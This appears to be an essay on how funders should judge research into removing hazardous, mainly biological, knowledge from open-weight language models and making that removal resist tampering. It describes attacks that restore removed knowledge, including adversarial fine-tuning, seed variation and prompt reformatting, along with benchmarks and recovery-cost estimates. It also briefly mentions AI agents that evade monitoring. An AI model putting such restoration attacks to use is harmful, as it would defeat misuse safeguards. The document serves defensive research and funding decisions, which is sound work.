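The clearest reason safety funders give for removing knowledge from models is to prevent biological misuse. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals, sought ways to remove hazardous knowledge so that a model would be "incapable of assisting in biological misuse". The fund acknowledged that existing methods usually fail against fine-tuning and adversarial prompts, and it listed tamper resistance for open-weight models as a separate topic. It planned to start with eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity, at $350,000 to $600,000 each, but unlearning was only one of several topics listed.

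Open Philanthropy also cites bioweapons and AI agents that evade monitoring. It says existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information, so it evidently saw their poor record as a reason to look for better ones. But it didn't make that search a priority. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas and marked its favourites with a star. Of the five areas in the group on adversarial machine learning, only robust unlearning had no star. No funder has come closer than this to publishing a view of the next best use of the money. The starred areas included testing whether developers can control an uncooperative AI and looking for inputs that make models misbehave.

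One grant from this call went to Carnegie Mellon University. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025) records $584,108 over two years for work led by Virginia Smith and Steven Wu to develop robust unlearning techniques. The record does not mention a target.

Public funding has broader aims. The US National Science Foundation is supporting Sijia Liu at Michigan State University with $268,000 to make language models forget "harmful or misleading information" (Mroczek, 2025, *CSE researchers add $1.16 million in new research*). It also gave Mengdi Huai $300,000 to work on the privacy and security problems that arise when companies delete people's data from models (Iowa State University, *Mengdi Huai Awarded NSF Grant for Machine Unlearning*). Huai's grant has little to do with weapons, so a funder who counted all spending on "unlearning" would overestimate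 the effort on safety.

According to the University of Texas at Austin, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences is funding Liu and Atlas Wang to remove sensitive knowledge from AI models' written reasoning as well as their final answers. Arb Research also lists the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian government AI safety institutes, and companies such as Google and Microsoft among the field's funders.

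Researchers at the British institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, where the stated motive was to keep models open. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, senior author Yarin Gal describes the challenge as building models "that we can distribute to all without raising risks of misuse". On this view, removal also lets developers release useful models they would otherwise keep closed, and a funder who agrees should add that benefit to the expected value.

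None of these funders states a recovery cost. Open Philanthropy's test is whether the attacker succeeds, and the AI Safety Fund asked for methods "resistant to adversarial prompting and fine-tuning" without saying how resistant. A method that costs an attacker $15 to reverse and one that costs $1 million could both fit that description.

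## Which results should change the funding decision

Once a funder has set a threshold, experiments could disprove the claims that make up the pessimistic case. The passing results below are judgement calls, and a funder with a different threshold might choose different ones. Choosing them before the data come in makes it harder to explain away a failure.

| Pessimistic claim | Result that would overturn it | Published work so far |
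|---|---|---|
| Unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights | A never-trained ratio of at least 0.8 on a modern model with tens of billions of parameters | Shilov and colleagues reached about 1, with 254 million parameters |
| Removal gets weaker as models grow | The attacker's share of pretraining compute stops falling | Rathi and Radford found a falling share up to 1.8 billion parameters |
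| A determined outsider will find a cheap attack | Independent attackers fail with a stated budget and a free choice of method | Casper and colleagues put the record against outside testers at several hundred steps |
| Usable help comes back as cheaply as test answers | Recovery costs more than the threshold on long tasks as well as factual questions | Almost untested |
| Supplied documents make removal pointless | A filtered model stays far behind an unfiltered one when both have the same library | Failed on easy questions in *Deep Ignorance*, untested on hard ones |
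| Durable removal ruins nearby fields | A loss worth less than 5% of training compute in neighbouring subjects, with specialists confirming that the answers are still useful | Mixed, and few teams measure it |

### Model size

The most direct evidence on model size comes from *DETER* (2026), which describes a way of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. The team counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed for a suppressed model to match an unfiltered one, then divided by the number that a filtered model of the same size needed. This is the never-trained ratio measured in tokens. Stronger suppression at first made recovery harder with little loss of general ability, but beyond some point it reduced general ability much more and added hardly any resistance. Larger models had a better trade-off and could also reach a higher maximum resistance. This is the trend a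 funder should hope for, although the test covered only medicine and an attacker who only trained on papers.

A recovery share that stopped falling would be a clear pass, but it is a stricter test than it looks. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* assumes that recovery cost follows a power law:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^k

If developers train larger models on proportionally more text, pretraining compute grows as N², where N is the number of parameters. If recovery cost grows as N^k, its share of pretraining compute changes as N^(k − 2), so the share stays level only if k is 2. If the attacker needs the same number of tokens at every model size, k is 1 and the share falls. The falling share that Rathi and Radford found therefore shows only that k was below 2 in their models.

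The post asks what k would keep recovery above $10,000 for three years. It starts from the roughly $200 attack on the 7-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* model. It assumes that the cost of computing falls 1.4-fold a year if only hardware improves, or 4.2-fold if training methods improve too. Recovery would have to cost about $27,000 today in the slower case and $740,000 in the faster one. The formula then requires these values of k:

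| Model size | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 0.8 | 1.4 |

A k of 1 would be enough for the largest open models if hardware were the only thing that improved, but it would be far too low for a 70-billion-parameter model. According to the post, k will probably be below 1 for many safeguards, because larger models learn from fewer examples and can work out more from related knowledge.

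These figures are uncertain because they depend on the $200 starting point. The $200 attack did not fully succeed, so the true cost could be higher. A later attack on the same model cost about $3 by an easier measure of success, and starting from $3 would raise the 1.1 in the table to 2.0. The calculation also leaves out the cost of collecting data. A funder should ask for recovery costs at three or more model sizes, at least one of them well above 7 billion parameters, and count a k clearly above 1 as progress even if the share is still falling.

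### Attackers who choose their own method

Researchers who test their own defences can miss simple attacks. TAR's developers reported that two attacks left the model near chance on WMDP's biology questions and that a third raised its score to about 45%. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran each of these attacks five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the original model's score.

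TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and put the average result in their main table. Twenty were variations of fine-tuning on the same data. Only two used a cheaper form of fine-tuning that broke the defence, so they counted for just a fourteenth of the average. The test format also mattered. An early version of the model scored about 25% with the standard prompt, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and graded its full answers.

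Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attackers a defence should stop, and compare this to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A rating for a model might specify $10,000 of computing, three months of work by two engineers, and free access to published papers. Testers should be able to design attacks for the particular defence within those limits, and they should earn more if they break it.

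*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) borrows another rule from engineering. Engineers test a safety-critical system under more stress than they expect it to face, just as they design a building to carry several times its normal load. By this rule, a funder worried about attackers with $10,000 might give the testers $50,000. The extra money would also account for attacks getting cheaper after release.

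Published defences are far from passing the recovery-cost test. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and found that fine-tuning could undo them within 16 steps. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, far more than outside testers have confirmed.

### Evaluation standards

No common standard for testing tamper resistance exists yet, though several research teams have proposed parts of one. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before releasing it.

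Che and colleagues score unlearning in a way that penalises general damage:

score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − chance)

Circuit breaking lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, so it scored (44 − 1) ÷ (70 − 25), or 0.96. TAR lowered accuracy almost as far, to 28%, but it also garbled the model's writing. Half of the general ability measure comes from a test of long written answers, so general ability fell by 38 points and TAR scored only 0.09. These scores describe the models before any attack. The best tampering attack brought the circuit-broken model back to 66%, which would lower its score to 0.07 with the same one-point loss of general ability.

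*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model. It counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, some attacked models gave seemingly harmful answers but had lost much of the ability that would make them useful to an attacker. At least one attack succeeded against every model, raising its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. These tests concerned refusals rather than missing knowledge, although the software can also test models that lack the knowledge.

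A limit on damage to the model is just as important when testing a defence. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, three of the 11 unlearned models that the team attacked recovered little only because general damage had stopped them from working properly.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measure each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point they multiply its error rate on WMDP biology by its general accuracy, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no added defence, came first with 0.358. TAR came last with 0.145, behind an ordinary Llama model at 0.316. If an undefended model can beat every defended one, the score does not measure how much a defence adds. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found no link between resistance and model size, but most of their 11 models had no defence and none had more than 8 billion parameters,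 so this is weak evidence about how removal scales.

None of these three frameworks includes the monetary cost of recovery or a comparison attack on a model never trained on the removed knowledge. Adding both would probably cost a funder much less than developing a new defence.

### Long tasks, documents and nearby fields

Most relearning studies measure short answers or how well the model predicts text, but an attacker may need a plan in which every step is right. If a recovered model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will produce a 20-step plan without a mistake 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time. Improving from 95% to 99% would barely raise the score on a factual test, yet it more than doubles the share of plans without a mistake. The cost of recovering facts may therefore understate the cost of recovering useful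 help.

Recovery cost could also overstate the protection that removal provides, because a model that reasons well can fill gaps in its knowledge. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that no longer knows one chemical synthesis might find another route from different materials. Testers could study both effects safely by removing knowledge of a harmless subject, such as brewing, and asking the model to plan and troubleshoot a long process before and after relearning.

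The test with documents should use tasks of this kind too. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find answers on the web more effectively than other people do, and that the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test on large models. Testers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same library and calculate

protection left = gap between the models with the library ÷ gap without it

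If the unfiltered model completes 70% of tasks without the library and the filtered model completes 30%, the gap is 40 points. If they complete 80% and 70% with the library, the gap falls to 10 points, and a quarter of the protection is left. The testers would then have to fine-tune both models and repeat the comparison, since an attacker can use both fine-tuning and the library.

Shilov and colleagues measure the damage to related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, as lost training compute, using the idea behind the effective compute slowdown. If a model trained with 10²¹ operations predicts chemistry text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10²⁰, the developer has lost 10% of the compute as far as chemistry is concerned. If the model cost $100 million to train, that loss is worth about $10 million.

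An average score can miss serious failures. Qi and colleagues asked a later version of TAR 100 harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and the model often replied with nonsense. Its MMLU score had fallen from 66% to 55%, but its score on a test of school mathematics had fallen much further, from 74% to 5%. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model did (32% compared with 22% on one test). Specialists in neighbouring fields should therefore read a treated model's answers before a funder counts the model as a pass.

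### How much a pass or a failure should count

The cheapest successful attack sets the recovery cost, so one real recovery for $50 disproves the claim that recovery costs at least $10,000, however many other attacks have failed. A failed attack can only raise the lower bound on the cost of attacks of that kind.

Suppose a funder gives a new method a 10% chance of being robust, meaning that recovery costs more than the threshold. A weak test passes 90% of robust methods and 50% of fragile ones. After a pass,

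chance that the method is robust = (10% × 90%) ÷ (10% × 90% + 90% × 50%) ≈ 17%

A strong test also passes 90% of robust methods, but only 5% of fragile ones. After a pass,

chance that the method is robust = (10% × 90%) ÷ (10% × 90% + 90% × 5%) ≈ 67%

Testers can run the test on methods that have already been broken to estimate how many fragile methods would pass. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* provides data on nine unlearned models. At the gentlest attack setting, seven of the nine stayed below the target. A test that used only this setting would pass 78% of fragile methods, and a pass would raise the probability that a method is robust from 10% to just 11%. When the attack used the best setting for each model, all nine failed the test. This version looks much stronger, but with only nine models, the true pass rate among fragile methods could still be as high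 as 28%.

Nguyen and colleagues found that after three passes over relearning text, their protected model scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions, while the ordinary NPO model rose to 51%. This is an improvement over NPO, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the method would withstand an attacker with $10,000, because many fragile methods might also withstand three passes.

Repeating a weak test helps only if the attacks are really different. Five independent weak passes would count for about as much as one strong pass. But a funder who treated weak passes against 20 variants of one attack as independent would raise the estimated chance that the method is robust from 10% to over 99.99%, even though one attack of another kind could still show that it is fragile.

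The calculation assumes that 10% of robust methods will fail the test, because tests are sometimes wrong. For instance, an attack may teach the model to guess the answers without restoring any knowledge. Before giving up on a method, the funder should have any easy recovery checked with fill-in questions or long tasks. If the check confirms that the knowledge came back, the chance that the method is robust falls to zero.

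When a method fails, the chance that some other method will work falls much less than the chance that the failed one will. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that robust unlearning is possible and that, if it is, one method in ten would achieve it. After nine independent failures, the chance that it is possible is still 28%. The real figure should be higher, since many of the methods tried so far are similar and probably fail for the same reasons.

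### Testing the ceiling first

Unlearning alone cannot raise an attacker's recovery cost above the cost of teaching the subject to a model that was never trained on it, provided the attacker can undo any side effect that makes the weights harder to train. If teaching costs $500 and the threshold is $10,000, no unlearning method can meet the threshold, including methods not yet invented. One successful teaching run that costs less than the threshold would settle the question for a given model and subject, which many more failures of individual methods could not do.

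A funder should therefore measure the ceiling before paying for better unlearning. The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* are public, so another team could run 100 different attacks of the size used in that study for about $23,000 in computing. Training one more filtered model of the same size would cost roughly $46,000 at November 2026 H100 prices. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about $4.6 million. At that scale, the funder would probably need help from a developer that already filters its data.

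Suppose a funder is considering a $600,000 grant for unlearning and thinks there is a 60% chance that the ceiling is below the threshold. Spending about $70,000 to test the ceiling first would save an expected $360,000 if the test always detected a low ceiling, or $180,000 if it detected a low ceiling half the time. If the attacks in the test failed, the funder would have somewhat more reason to make the grant, but no guarantee that the ceiling was high enough.

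A low ceiling on a small model may not apply to a large one, which is another reason to measure k. But the ceiling also falls over time as training gets cheaper. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* gives the example of Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of genomes that cost about $10 million to train. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, an attacker could train an equivalent from scratch for under $100,000 in about four years, and no safeguard in the original would matter much after that.

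The main objection to giving the ceiling so much weight is that developers can combine removal with other defences. Suppose reviving suppressed knowledge costs $2, teaching it to a model that never learned it costs $1,000, and a separate defence makes all training ten times as expensive. That defence alone raises the recovery cost to $20, perfect removal alone raises it to $1,000, and the two together raise it to $10,000. A removal method that falls short of the threshold by itself could therefore be essential to a combination that meets it.

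This is a good argument in principle, but the evidence for it is thin. *Deep Ignorance* reports that circuit breaking stopped a filtered model from using supplied documents, but only until the model was fine-tuned. An informed attacker can also cancel most of the effect of slower training. A proposal that depends on a combination should therefore name the other defences, and testers should attack the full combination in any order they choose. The ceiling also matters little for a project that only needs the removal to survive harmless fine-tuning by ordinary users.

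### Results that should reduce funding further

Independent testers might teach a thoroughly filtered modern model its missing subject for under $1,000, including the cost of finding the data. If the model then did well on long tasks, a funder with a $10,000 threshold should stop paying for unlearning as a lone defence against determined attackers and expect less from filtering. A k near zero would be nearly as bad, because larger models would then cost no more to attack and would need much less text.

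If other teams repeated the weight-rewriting experiments by Rosati and colleagues with fill-in questions, and the filtered model no longer scored below the unfiltered one, the best evidence that filtering is durable would no longer hold.

The experiment with documents could weaken the case for funding even more. If a filtered model with a library of papers did as well on hard tasks as an unfiltered one, attackers would have no reason to retrain it, and a high recovery cost would not stop them. Funders should also cut back if someone showed that a single cheap dataset restored the knowledge in many different models, since later attackers would then pay only for computing.

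Another report that fine-tuning reverses RMU should not change the budget, because researchers would expect that result whether or not a better method exists.
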